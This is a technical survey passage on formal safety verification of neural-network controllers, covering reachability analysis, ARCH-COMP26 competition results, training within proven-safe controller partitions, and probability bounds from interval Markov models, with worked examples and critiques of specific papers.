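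Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, apply the same idea to a backward method that does not need boxes or zonotopes. They choose a function l(x) that is positive at safe states and zero or negative at unsafe ones. V(x, t) is the smallest value of l that the system reaches from state x between time t and the end of the horizon, if disturbances and sensor errors are as harmful as possible. A state is safe if V is positive there. They compute V on a grid by solving a partial differential equation backwards from the final time. When the controller is a network, alpha-beta-CROWN computes the range of its outputs for every possible sensor reading at each grid point, and the solver assumes the worst control input in that range.

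One of their tests is a lunar rover that navigates by camera. With its headlights off, the possible position error grows by 0.1 metres per second in each direction, and the heading error by 0.02 radians per second. The network imitates an MPC law, and its potentially unsafe region was larger than the law's, partly because the imitation was imperfect and partly because the bounds on the network were loose. For the MPC law, they also ran 10,000 simulations from each grid state, with random errors. The simulations missed many unsafe states because random errors rarely combine in the worst way. The analysis also shows how long the rover can safely drive before it has to switch the lights on.

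In the other test, a network estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images, and a simple formula converts the estimate into a steering command. The aircraft is guaranteed to stay on the runway for 20 seconds if the estimation errors remain within limits that contain 99.68 per cent of the errors on the test images. Those images came from a flight simulator, so errors on a real runway could be different.

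Lin and colleagues also compared their grid method with NNV 2.0 on a ReLU controller for a rover with one obstacle. NNV's unsafe region was 1.9 times as large as theirs with a 0.5-second horizon and 3.2 times as large with a 2.5-second horizon. The difference is partly due to how they ran NNV, enclosing the set in boxes at every step, which caused the wrapping effect. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, and the grid method took 27 seconds on a graphics processor.

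The grid is also the method's main limitation. With 100 points for each of three state variables and for time, the headlight problem has 100 million grid points. A quadrotor with 12 state variables would need 10²⁴ points, not counting time. The solver computes V only approximately, so a strict proof would need a bound on the numerical error.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth round of the ARCH-COMP competition for neural network controllers, in which four set-based tools attempted 12 problems. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN bounds for the network with Taylor models for the plant. JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models, and immrax computes intervals and polytopes using CROWN.

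Most of the plants follow differential equations, and the controller updates the plant's input at fixed intervals, so a proof also covers the motion between updates. The table gives times in seconds for proofs that cover the full initial set. "False" means the tool found a violation.

| Problem | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
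| Cart with a rotating weight (ReLU) | 4 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | inconclusive | 67.3 | 824.7 |
| Double pendulum, second controller | 4 | false | false | false |
| Airplane | 12 | false | false | false |
| Attitude control | 6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | inconclusive |
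| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 411.6 | 134.9 | inconclusive |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | inconclusive | no result | inconclusive |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | inconclusive | inconclusive | no result |

The remaining problem, VerticalCAS, is an aircraft collision-avoidance system that advises the pilot to climb or descend. Its specification allows the pilot several accelerations for each piece of advice, but the tools analyzed only a fixed rule, such as always choosing the middle acceleration. At one of the four initial climb rates, the aircraft stayed clear of the intruder with the middle acceleration but not with the worst one. At the two steepest initial descent rates, the tools found violations even with the middle acceleration.

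CORA proved the quadrotor specification in 33 seconds, although it was inconclusive on the quadrotor in the comparison with CLIPPER. The setups differed, and CORA's developers tuned its parameters for each competition problem, so an inconclusive result may be due to the settings as much as the method. CROWN-Reach also proved the quadrotor specification, by dividing the initial set into 1,024 pieces.

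No tool proved the docking specification, which limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the limit being nonlinear. Another likely reason is that the specification leaves almost no margin. At the nearest and fastest initial state, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so even a slight overestimate of the reachable set overlaps the unsafe region. JuliaReach did prove the specification when the range of initial velocities was half as wide.

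The pole on a cart is instead difficult because the sets have to stay accurate for 400 control steps before the requirement begins. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, and the specification applies from 8 to 10 seconds. CORA succeeded only after the initial range of each variable was reduced to 40 per cent of its width, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the initial set's original volume.

The plant model can affect the result. immrax assumes that the controller updates the control input continuously, and under that assumption the single pendulum violates the specification that the other three tools proved. For attitude control, immrax's results table lists a violation, but the accompanying text reports a proof.

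The verdicts were almost the same as in 2025, and the main change was that JuliaReach ran faster. All the networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The navigation results suggest that training can make a controller much easier to verify. The standard and robust controllers both have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, but the developers trained the robust one on sets of states rather than single states. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify the standard controller, but only 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one.

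## Training a network inside a family already proved safe

Training on sets of states made one of the navigation controllers much easier to verify, but the controller still needed a separate proof afterwards, and that proof could have failed. In their 2021 paper, Sun and Shoukry do the proof before training. For each part of the state space, they compute which affine control laws keep the plant safe, then train a ReLU network that can use only those laws. The proof covers every such network, so further training doesn't require a new one.

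### Cells and controller partitions

The method divides the state space into boxes called cells, and also treats each obstacle and the goal as a cell. It divides the permitted values of the gain K and offset b in the affine law u = Kx + b into boxes called controller partitions. A network may use several affine laws within one cell, as long as they all come from the same partition.

For every cell q and partition P, a reachability program encloses all the states that the plant could reach in one step:

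Post(q, P) = { f(x, Kx + b) : x in q and (K, b) in P }

The reachable sets in the previous section were for one known network, but this set covers every network whose laws in q belong to P. If the enclosure overlaps another cell, the program records a possible move from q to that cell under P.

In the running example, suppose K can be anywhere from −0.2 to 0 and b anywhere from −1 to 1, and let the states beyond ±4 be the obstacle. Divide the other states into eight cells of length 1, and the range of b into four partitions of length 0.5. For a positive state, the most negative offsets push hardest towards zero. The table shows the possible next states for the partition with these offsets, and for one half as long:

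| Cell | b from −1 to −0.5 | b from −1 to −0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 0.7 | −1 to 0.45 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 to 1.9 | 0 to 1.65 |
| 2 to 3 | 1 to 3.1 | 1 to 2.85 |
| 3 to 4 | 2 to 4.3 | 2 to 4.05 |

The algorithm then works backwards from the obstacle. It deletes a cell if every partition could lead to the obstacle or to an already deleted cell, and repeats until no more cells qualify. With four partitions, the first round deletes the cell from 3 to 4, because even the best choice allows a next state of 4.3. The second round deletes the cell from 2 to 3, because even the best choice allows a next state of 3.1, which lies in the cell just deleted. These rounds also delete the matching cells on the negative side. A third round deletes nothing, so the safe cells cover −2 to 2. For each safe cell, the algorithm keeps the partitions that can lead only to other safe cells. The cell from 1 to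 2 keeps one partition, and the cell from 0 to 1 keeps three.

With eight partitions, the algorithm keeps the cell from 2 to 3, and the safe cells cover −3 to 3. It still deletes the cell from 3 to 4, although a constant input of −1 would keep every state in that cell safe. The partition that contains this input also contains −0.75, which takes the state from 4 to 4.05. Halving the partitions once more would let the algorithm keep the cell. Coarse partitions can make the set of safe starting states smaller than necessary, but they never make the proof unsound.

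### Why the remaining cells are safe

Sun and Shoukry's Theorem 5 states that the plant never enters an obstacle if it starts in a safe cell and the controller always uses laws from a partition that the algorithm kept for the current cell. Every safe cell has at least one such partition, because the algorithm deletes cells that have none.

To prove the theorem, take any state x in a safe cell q and any permitted law. The next state lies in Post(q, P), and so in one of the cells that the enclosure overlaps. The algorithm kept P because all of these cells are safe, so the next state is also in a safe cell. The same argument applies to every later step. The union of the safe cells is therefore an invariant set, and checking single steps proves safety for unlimited time.

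This doesn't conflict with the undecidability results, because the algorithm may delete cells that a suitable controller could keep safe, or even delete all of them. The argument also holds only if the cells cover every state the plant can reach, so anything outside the grid has to count as an obstacle.

### Correcting the output layer

Ordinary training may produce a network whose laws lie outside the chosen partition. Sun and Shoukry train a small local network for each safe cell, then correct it with a step they call projection, which changes the weights as little as possible to bring every law within the partition.

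The projection changes only the output layer. The local network has the form Wh(x) + c, where h(x) is the output of the last hidden layer. The hidden layers alone determine the linear regions, so the regions stay fixed when W and c change. Within each region, h(x) is a known affine function, so the region's gain and offset are linear in W and c. Requiring them to lie in the partition therefore gives a list of linear inequalities. If the projection also changed the hidden layers, the regions would move and the constraints would no longer be linear.

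The projection should also change the control input as little as possible. For one input, the change at x is at most

|ΔW₁|h₁(x) + |ΔW₂|h₂(x) + … + |Δc|

because hidden units never have negative outputs. On each region this bound is affine in x, so its largest value occurs at a corner, and there are finitely many corners to check. Minimising the largest value under the partition's constraints is a linear program.

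For example, take the cell from 2 to 3 in the running example, with b between −1 and −0.75. Suppose training gives the local network

u = −0.6 − 0.3·relu(x − 2.5)

Before correction, the network outputs −0.6 for x below 2.5 and −0.3x + 0.15 above it, and neither of these control laws is in the partition. The linear program keeps the breakpoint at 2.5 and sets the output weight to 0 and the bias to −0.75, so the corrected network always outputs −0.75. The correction changes the control input by at most 0.15, while the bound the program minimises is 0.3.

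The original network was already safe in this example, since it maps states between 2 and 3 to states between 1.8 and 2.85. The projection changed it only because its coefficients were outside the permitted box. To make such corrections smaller, Sun and Shoukry favour the chosen partition during training. In imitation learning, they use only examples that some law in the partition could produce, and in reinforcement learning, they give high rewards to inputs that meet the same condition.

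The linear program might also have no solution. In the example, the hidden unit is inactive below 2.5, so the gain there is zero for any output weights. If the partition required a gain between −0.2 and −0.1, no change to the output layer could provide it, and the hidden layer would need more training. Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2023) make the related criticism in *Failing with Grace* that the method relies heavily on having enough data to train weights that belong to the safe partitions. A method in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) starts instead from a controller already certified as safe. It adds a network whose last layer is initially zero, so the combined controller is identical to the certified one at first, and later projects the network's weights to preserve safety.

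Each linear region adds constraints, so the number of regions limits the size of the local networks. Sun and Shoukry's robot has three state variables and each local network has four hidden units, so each network has at most 15 regions.

### Why reaching the goal needs a separate check

Safety requires that no law in the partition leads to a bad cell, so it holds whichever of these laws the network learns, but whether the state reaches the goal depends on the law. Suppose the goal of the running example, |x| ≤ 0.5, is its own cell, and the neighbouring cell from 0.5 to 1 uses the partition of laws with b between −0.5 and 0. Every law in this partition is safe, but the constant input −0.15 keeps a state at 0.75 there forever, while −0.4 moves it from 0.75 to 0.5, which is in the goal.

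Sun and Shoukry therefore use the partitions only to make success more likely. For each cell and partition, a backward analysis finds the states from which some law in the partition leads to a cell fewer moves from the goal. The algorithm chooses the safe partition for which these states fill the largest part of the cell. This ranking does not guarantee success, because the best law may differ from state to state and training may not find it.

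After training, a one-step reachability calculation can check each local network. If every network sends all the states in its cell to cells closer to the goal, the number of remaining moves falls at every step, so every trajectory reaches the goal. If one network fails this test, the system is still safe, and only that network needs more training.

Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) face the same limit in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*. They compute a sequence of safe sets backwards from the goal, so that every state in one set has a permitted input that leads to the next set despite disturbances. They then train a network to steer towards the centre of the next set. Since the network might not output an input that leads there, they test the finished controller with conformal prediction, which gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

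### The wheeled robot and the PiCar

Sun and Shoukry simulated a robot that moves at a fixed speed while the controller sets its turning rate every 0.1 seconds. The state is the robot's position and heading. They divided one workspace into 552 equal cells and another into 904 cells of different sizes, and used 160 controller partitions for each.

For the first workspace, computing the reachable sets and the graph of possible moves took 135 seconds on one processor core, and finding the safe cells took 0.06 seconds. Collecting examples from a nonlinear MPC controller took another 367 seconds, and training and projecting the local networks took 463 seconds. Sun and Shoukry projected each network only once, at the end. The plotted trajectories all avoided the obstacles and reached the goal, including some that started close to an obstacle or heading towards one. These trajectories are the only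 evidence given for reaching the goal, as the results of the cell-by-cell test are not reported.

Sun and Shoukry also trained three ordinary networks on the same examples without any safety constraint. The smallest had two hidden layers of 10 units, and the largest had three of 128. For each network, they found starting states that led to a collision, and their own controller avoided the obstacles from the same states. They looked for failures and did not measure how often the ordinary networks fail.

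The safety proof treats the robot as a point and covers its position only at 0.1-second intervals, so a designer has to enlarge the obstacles to allow for the robot's width and its motion between those times.

In a physical test, a small car called the PiCar ran a controller on a Raspberry Pi while a motion-capture system measured its state. Sun and Shoukry trained the local networks by reinforcement learning and added a bounded disturbance to the car's model to allow for modelling errors. The car completed several laps of a track without violating the safety property. The proof applies to the real car only if the disturbance bound covers the real modelling errors, and a few laps are weak evidence that it does.

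### What the grid costs

Sun and Shoukry say that the running time grows linearly with the number of cells and the number of partitions. Their measurements support this for the partitions and for computing the reachable sets. But when they doubled the number of cells from 552 to 1,104, the time to build the graph quadrupled from 82 to 333 seconds. Doubling the cells in the other workspace also quadrupled the time. One would expect this if the program compares the successors of every cell with every other cell.

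The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Sun and Shoukry measured this on a simple linear plant:

| State variables | Cells | Reachable sets | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 | 0.6 s | 0.7 s |
| 4 | 276 | 2.7 s | 2.6 s |
| 6 | 1,104 | 11.7 s | 34.2 s |
| 8 | 4,416 | 57.1 s | 521 s |
| 10 | 17,664 | 258 s | 9,840 s |

They describe the time for ten variables as reasonable, and much of the work could run in parallel. The number of cells doubles with each new variable, so the grid splits each additional variable into only two intervals. With ten variables, ten intervals each would give ten billion cells. If the trend continued, building the graph for a plant with 12 variables, such as the quadrotor in the verification competition, would take about two days even with the coarse grid.

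This test used a fixed number of controller partitions, although the laws have more coefficients in higher dimensions. With ten state variables and two inputs, a law has 22 coefficients. Splitting each coefficient's range in half would give 4.2 million partitions.

### The combined controller is not a ReLU network

Sun and Shoukry combine the local networks into one controller by attaching a switch to each network. A step function for each face of the network's cell outputs 1 if the state is on the inner side and 0 otherwise. The switch is the product of these values, so it is 1 inside the cell and 0 outside. The controller multiplies each local network's output by its switch and adds up the results.

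In the first workspace, 400 cells remained after the analysis, so the combined controller has 1,600 ReLU units, plus 2,400 step functions for the six faces of each box. Its output can jump where two cells meet. Because a ReLU network is always continuous, the combined controller is generally not a ReLU network, even though each local network is. A verifier for ReLU networks therefore cannot check it without changes.

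The invariance argument does not need continuity, so these jumps do not affect the safety proof. However, as Sun and Shoukry define the step functions, both switches are on when the state is exactly on an edge shared by two cells, and the controller adds two control inputs. Assigning each edge to only one cell avoids this. Sensor errors are a more practical problem, because a small error near an edge can make the controller use the neighbouring cell's local network, which the proof covers only in that cell.

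The 2024 paper by the same researchers extends the approach to temporal logic tasks and random dynamics.

### Training with exact reachable sets

Other methods avoid the grid by computing the network's reachable set during training. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (Chung and Kousik, 2025) uses hybrid zonotopes, which are zonotopes in which the coefficients must satisfy linear equations and some can only be −1 or 1. A single hybrid zonotope can therefore represent a set made of many separate pieces, and the two-valued coefficients can encode which ReLU units are active. This lets the method compute the image of a set under a ReLU network exactly, without splitting the set into cells.

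The network is safe if this image does not overlap the unsafe region, which a mixed-integer linear program can check. But a yes-or-no result does not show how to improve the network during training. Chung and Kousik therefore scale the sets and use a linear relaxation to measure how close they are to being separate. For example, a set from −2.6 to 2.6 would have to grow by a factor of 1.54 to reach an obstacle at 4, while a set from −5 to 5 would have to shrink to 0.8 of its size to stop overlapping it. Training can gradually increase this factor until it passes 1, and the exact check then confirms that the sets do not overlap.

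They applied this to networks with up to 240 neurons. In one test, they trained a controller that keeps the plant inside a non-convex set whenever it starts there. In another, they planned safe motions for a car that drifts while parallel parking. The trained controller is one ordinary ReLU network, without switches or hundreds of local networks. However, training may fail, and failure does not show whether a safe network exists. Sun and Shoukry's method identifies a set of safe starting states before training begins.

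In *ShardNet*, Chung and Kousik (2026) avoid this uncertainty by correcting the network's output instead of its weights. For each state, they describe the safe outputs as a union of polyhedra. A second network estimates which polyhedron is nearest, and a final layer moves the output to the closest point in it. In the running example, the input at x = 3 must be between −6.6 and −0.6 to keep the next state within 3 of zero, so the layer would change −0.4 to −0.6. Safety then holds throughout training, provided that every state has at least one safe output. On double integrators, plants whose input sets their acceleration, the controllers stayed safe from all the verified states and had a third of the objective loss of an earlier repair method. However, the controller must solve a small optimisation problem at every step.

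Larger systems have so far required looser sets. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) combines Taylor models with CROWN bounds in a program that can also compute how the reachable set changes with the network's weights. The storage for each set grows with the square of the number of state variables instead of exponentially, and the tests include systems with up to 72 dimensions. The training objective penalizes large reachable sets, which makes a proof more likely to succeed but does not guarantee that the trained controller is safe.

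### Limiting the size of violations

Vlantis and colleagues calculate how large violations can be when training may not remove them all. They consider a robot with a polygonal body moving among obstacles. Their method divides the robot's positions and headings into cells, encloses the next states from each cell in a box, and adds a penalty to the training objective for the part of each box outside the safe cells. If the total penalty reaches zero, the safe set is invariant. Otherwise, the parts of the boxes outside the safe cells show where violations can happen and how large they can be. The method also splits cells whose boxes extend too far outside the safe set and merges cells where a fine division is unnecessary.

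This works for any continuous, strictly increasing activation function, and the experiments use tanh networks. *Failing with Grace* (2021), a longer version of the paper, reports these changes after 50 rounds of retraining:

| Hidden layers | Cells after first refinement | Volume outside the safe set | Cells with possible violations | Imitation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 50 units | 6,990 | −84.6% | −31.6% | +7.2% |
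| 3 of 50 units, coarser cells | 1,180 | −54.4% | −15.3% | +5.6% |
| 2 of 50 units | 5,536 | −30.9% | −9.5% | +7.4% |

Most of the cells with possible violations remained in all three cases, so none of these controllers has been proved safe. Some of the remaining violations may appear only because the boxes are loose.

The bound also covers only one step. In the running example, a bound might show that a controller takes no state between −3 and 3 beyond 3.1, but the next step could start from 3.1, where the bound does not apply. Repeated small violations could add up to a large one. Vlantis and colleagues leave bounds over several steps to future work. Their robot can move directly in any direction, which makes it easier to control than the wheeled robot in Sun and Shoukry's experiments.

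## Probability bounds from finite Markov models

The safety proofs described so far cover every disturbance in a bounded set. With Gaussian noise, which has no bound, a proof can show only that failure is unlikely. One way to show this is to divide the plant's states into finitely many cells, bound the probability of moving from each cell to every other, and calculate the chance of failure from these bounds.

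### What unbounded noise changes

Suppose the noise in the running example is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.5 and independent at each step. From x = 3, the state leaves |x| ≤ 4 in one step with probability about 0.0026, as found earlier. No other state between −3 and 3 has a mean next state further from zero, so none has a higher risk, and 0.0026 is an upper bound for the whole range.

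Even so, □(|x| ≤ 4) has probability zero. At x = 0 both limits are eight standard deviations away, and the noise exceeds that distance about once in 10¹⁵ steps. The system is at least as likely to leave from any other state in the range, so the probability of staying for T steps is at most (1 − 10⁻¹⁵)ᵀ, which tends to zero as T grows. With noise like this, an "always" property can have a useful guarantee only over a finite horizon.

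A reach-avoid formula without a time limit can still hold with high probability, because its safety requirement can end when the state reaches the goal. From x = 3, the probability that the state comes within 0.5 of zero before leaving |x| ≤ 4 is more than 95 per cent.

A bound for several steps has to account for how likely the state is to be in each part of the range, so multiplying 0.0026 by the number of steps does not give a valid bound. After the first step the state may lie between 3 and 4, where the risk is much higher. From x = 4, the mean of the next state is 3.8, and the chance of leaving the range is 34 per cent.

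### Cells with probability intervals

A finite Markov chain has a fixed probability for each move between its states. If the states are cells, one probability is not enough, because two plant states in the same cell can have different chances of reaching a given target. An interval Markov chain therefore has a lower and an upper bound for each move. In *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2024) define these bounds as the smallest and largest probabilities of landing in the target, over all plant states in the source cell. They use interval Markov decision processes, which add a choice of actions in each cell so that an algorithm can design the controller, but there is no such choice when the controller is fixed.

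The running example is symmetric around zero, so its cells can be ranges of the distance from zero. From a distance between 2 and 3, the mean of the next state is between 1.4 and 2.6 from zero, which gives these bounds:

| Distance from zero after one step | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.0007 | 0.212 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.114 | 0.683 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.114 | 0.683 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.0007 | 0.209 |
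| more than 4 | 0.0000001 | 0.0026 |

To get a guarantee, the analysis imagines an adversary who chooses the probabilities at every step. They must lie within the intervals and add up to one. The plant's true probabilities are among the permitted choices, so the real loop cannot do worse than the adversary's worst choice. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, write this as a recursion for the probability of success. For a fixed controller it is

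pₖ₊₁(s) = min over γ of Σ γ(s′) pₖ(s′)

where γ is any permitted set of probabilities for the moves from cell s, and s′ runs over the possible next cells. The value p is fixed at 1 in the goal and at 0 in the unsafe cell. Repeating the calculation k times gives a bound for k steps, and for reach-avoid the values converge to a bound without a time limit.

For the chance of failure, the adversary maximises instead. In the example, the bounds for leaving in one step are 0.0026 from the cell between 2 and 3, and 0.345 from the cell between 3 and 4. The bound for leaving within two steps from the first of these cells is therefore

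0.0026 + 0.209 × 0.345 + 0.683 × 0.0026 ≈ 0.076

The true probability from x = 3, the worst state in the cell, is only about 0.009. The bound is loose because it treats every state between 3 and 4 as if it were at 4, although most trajectories that enter this cell are just above 3. Halving the cell length lowers the bound to 0.025.

### A linear plant with a ReLU controller

Shiqi Sun and colleagues (2021) calculate such bounds for a linear plant with Gaussian noise and a ReLU network that reads a laser scanner. They divide the workspace the same way as the 2018 laser study, which was by a different group, and extend its solver encoding. They calculate only upper bounds on the transition probabilities.

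The noise is added after the network chooses the control input, so the next state is normally distributed around a mean that the current state determines. The chance of landing in a target cell depends only on this mean. The cell is a polytope, so the next state lands in it only if it satisfies the inequality for every face. For a probability threshold q, Sun and colleagues define an augmented cell containing every mean for which each inequality holds with probability at least q. If the mean is outside the augmented cell, at least one inequality holds with probability below q, so the chance of landing in the target cell is also below q.

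In the running example, suppose the target is the interval from 3 to 4 and q = 0.1. A normal variable with standard deviation 0.5 is above 3 with probability at least 0.1 if its mean is at least 2.36, and it is below 4 with probability at least 0.1 if its mean is at most 4.64. The augmented cell therefore runs from 2.36 to 4.64. It shrinks as q increases and is empty when q is above about 0.84.

A solver then checks whether the source cell contains a state whose mean next state lies in the augmented target. The query includes the plant, the network and the activation pattern, as in the laser study, but has no random variables. If the solver finds no such state, q is an upper bound on the transition probability from every state in the source cell.

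Binary search approximates the smallest q for which the query has no solution. From the cell between 2 and 3, the largest mean is 2.6. The augmented target starts at 3 for q = 0.5 and at 2.66 for q = 0.25, both above 2.6, so the solver finds no solution. For q = 0.125 the target starts at 2.42, and the solver finds one. The search continues between 0.125 and 0.25 and approaches 0.212. Ten queries determine the value to within 0.001.

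The exact maximum is 0.209, so the method's bound is close to exact in one dimension. The bound can be looser in several dimensions because the method checks the faces separately. If the mean lies at the corner of a large square cell and the noise is independent in the two directions, checking each of the two nearby faces gives a bound of one half, but the state lands in the cell with probability one quarter.

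Gaussian noise gives every move between cells a positive probability, so the analysis cannot discard distant pairs of cells as impossible. With 100 cells and ten queries per ordered pair, it would need 100,000 queries.

### The recursion over several steps

Once the solver has bounded the transition probabilities, the failure bounds follow one step at a time. For zero steps, a cell's failure bound is 1 if it contains an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. The bound for k + 1 steps is then

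P̂ₖ₊₁(Sᵢ) = Σ P̂(Sᵢ, Sⱼ) P̂ₖ(Sⱼ)

where P̂(Sᵢ, Sⱼ) is the upper bound on moving from cell Sᵢ to cell Sⱼ, and the sum is over all possible next cells.

The formula printed in the preprint multiplies each transition bound by the failure bound of the source cell Sᵢ instead of the next cell Sⱼ. As printed, it would give any cell that contains no unsafe state a failure bound of zero at every horizon, however dangerous its neighbours are. This is probably a misprint, because the proof uses the failure bounds of the next cells, as the version above does.

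The failure probability covers only the state at step k, so a robot that is inside an obstacle at step 2 but outside it at step 3 does not count as a failure at step 3. In the running example, starting from x = 3, the state is beyond 4 at step 2 with a probability of about 0.008, while the probability that it has been there by step 2 is about 0.009. For the failure probability to cover the whole horizon, the unsafe cells must be absorbing, meaning that a trajectory never leaves them once it enters. Keeping their failure bound at 1 in every round has this effect. Gracia and Lahijanian require unsafe cells to be absorbing in their definition of a sound abstraction.

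### When the bounds add up to more than one

The simple sum can exceed any possible probability. Suppose a cell has three possible next cells, each with an upper transition bound of 0.7, and their failure bounds are 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The sum is

0.7 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.42

However, the three transition probabilities cannot all be 0.7, because they must add up to one. The worst permitted choice gives 0.7 to the most dangerous cell and the remaining 0.3 to the next:

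0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.34

To apply this rule in general, Sun and colleagues sort the next cells by failure bound and give each one its full transition bound, starting with the most dangerous, until the total reaches one. Lower bounds could reduce the result further. If at least 0.2 of the probability had to go to the cell with no risk, only 0.1 would be left for the second cell, and the bound would be 0.30.

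A second rule uses the distance between cells. If two augmented cells for a threshold p do not overlap, then for any mean, at least one of the two targets has a probability below p. The chance of landing in either target is therefore at most p plus the larger of their two transition bounds, if that larger bound is at least p. If this rule applies to the two dangerous cells in the example with p = 0.05, the bound on their combined probability falls from 1 to 0.75. Using the higher failure bound of 0.4 for both cells gives 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30, which is also lower than 0.34.

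The third improvement is to split cells. When the solver finds a state with a high probability of a dangerous transition, the algorithm cuts the cell so that this state and others like it fall on one side. The other side can then have a smaller upper bound on the probability of that transition. Splitting never makes the bounds worse, but it adds cells and therefore solver queries.

### The robot experiment

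Sun and colleagues tested the method on a simulated point robot moving on a plane with obstacles. Its next position is the current position plus the network's output and Gaussian noise. The network has 32 hidden units in three layers and receives only the laser measurements. Their failure bounds for horizons of 3, 6 and 9 steps were all tighter than those from a 2015 method by Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta on the same coarse division of the workspace.

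They also simulated about 10,000 trajectories from one cell. All the bounds were above the observed failure rate, and those that used both merging and splitting were closest to it. The gap widened as the horizon grew, as expected, since each step treats every state in a cell like the worst one. Part of the gap would remain even with perfect bounds, because the simulations average over starting states in the cell, while the bound must hold for the most dangerous one.

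This experiment supports the method on a small problem but provides little evidence about larger ones. The robot has two state variables and the simplest possible dynamics, and the study gives no running times. The agreement with the simulations from one cell is a check on the implementation rather than additional proof.

### Neural controllers with nonlinear plants

The augmented cells depend only on the mean and the noise, so they would also work for a nonlinear plant with additive Gaussian noise. However, the solver query works only if the plant's equation is linear, so other methods compute the possible next states differently.

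Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build interval models for neural policies that choose actions probabilistically. The network adds uncertainty to these models because it can give different action probabilities to two states in the same cell. Bacci and Parker bound these probabilities with mixed-integer programming and abstract interpretation, which calculates with sets of values, and they refine the cells where needed.

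*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) applies interval models to a camera-based controller. The plant is the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to gain momentum by rolling back and forth. The state is the car's position and velocity, and the dynamics are nonlinear. One network estimates the position from a noisy image, and a second uses that estimate and the true velocity to choose whether to push left, push right or coast.

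The method divides the states into 1,008 tiles and collects 100 images and position estimates from each one. It sorts the estimation errors into ranges and calculates a confidence interval for the probability of each range. It then uses the plant model and the controller to find which tiles the car can reach. The resulting model has about 23,000 transitions and took about 300 seconds to build on a laptop.

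The lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal within 200 steps was 0.9991 from each of two reported states. In both, the car is close to the goal and already moving towards it at or near full speed, so it needs only a few steps to arrive. These bounds are therefore weak evidence that the controller can handle the harder part of the task, in which the car first has to build up momentum.

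The guarantee also depends on the data. The bound holds if the intervals contain the true probabilities, which they do only with a stated confidence. As printed, the algorithm adjusts this confidence for the 11 error ranges in a tile but not for the number of tiles. With 95 per cent confidence per tile, up to about 50 of the 1,008 tiles could be expected to contain a wrong interval, so the confidence that the entire model is correct would be much lower than 95 per cent.

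The method can also miss possible moves between tiles, because it calculates only where the corners of a tile lead. For example, a network could push right at all the corners of a tile but left in a narrow strip in the middle, and the model would then miss the move to the left. Peper and colleagues' model included every transition they observed in simulated trajectories, and about five times as many transitions in total. The extra transitions make the bounds conservative but do not rule out a missing one.

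Tile size can determine whether the result is useful. In a simpler test, a robot with a conventional controller had to reach a waypoint whose position it could only estimate. When Peper and colleagues reduced the tile width from 1 unit to 0.5, the lower bound on the probability of success rose from 0.036 to 0.9998. Their main results for this robot, also with tiles of 0.5, range from 0.69 to 0.84 depending on the starting position, and they do not explain why these bounds are lower. In simulations without a shift in the noise, the robot succeeded in every run, so the bounds of 0.69 to 0.84 are probably very conservative.

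### The cost of larger models

Peper and colleagues needed about 120 seconds to build the model of the waypoint robot, which has 576 tiles and about 16,000 transitions. The mountain car's model has nearly twice as many tiles and took two and a half times as long. Memory for the transitions can be a tighter limit than build time. Mathiesen and colleagues point out that this memory generally grows with the square of the number of cells, and that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Four variables with 20 intervals each give 160,000 cells and 25.6 billion pairs of cells. Storing two eight-byte bounds for every pair would take about 410 gigabytes.

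Their solution applies when the noise affects each state variable independently. The model then stores separate bounds for each variable and multiplies them to bound the probability of a cell. In the same example, each cell needs 80 pairs of bounds instead of 160,000, and total storage falls to about 0.2 gigabytes. Mathiesen and colleagues obtained lower bounds above 0.95 for plants with six and seven state variables, where existing tools gave only trivial bounds. Some of the plant models were neural networks, but the algorithm chose the control inputs from a finite list. Verifying a neural controller would also require bounds on its output over every cell.

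Gracia and Lahijanian reduce a different source of looseness, which is that an interval model bounds each cell's probability separately. They divide the noise into ranges with known probabilities and calculate the possible next cells for each range. In one of their examples, the noise falls in its highest range with probability 0.2, and the plant then always moves to one of two cells, so those cells have a combined probability of at least 0.2. But neither cell is certain to be reached, so each has a lower bound of zero in the interval model, and the adversary can avoid both.

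Their alternative keeps the probability of each noise range fixed and lets the adversary choose only among the next cells for that range. They prove that its bounds are never looser than those of the interval model built from the same division. They tested it on systems without neural controllers: two unicycle models, one of them nonlinear with three state variables, and heating systems with two to four rooms.

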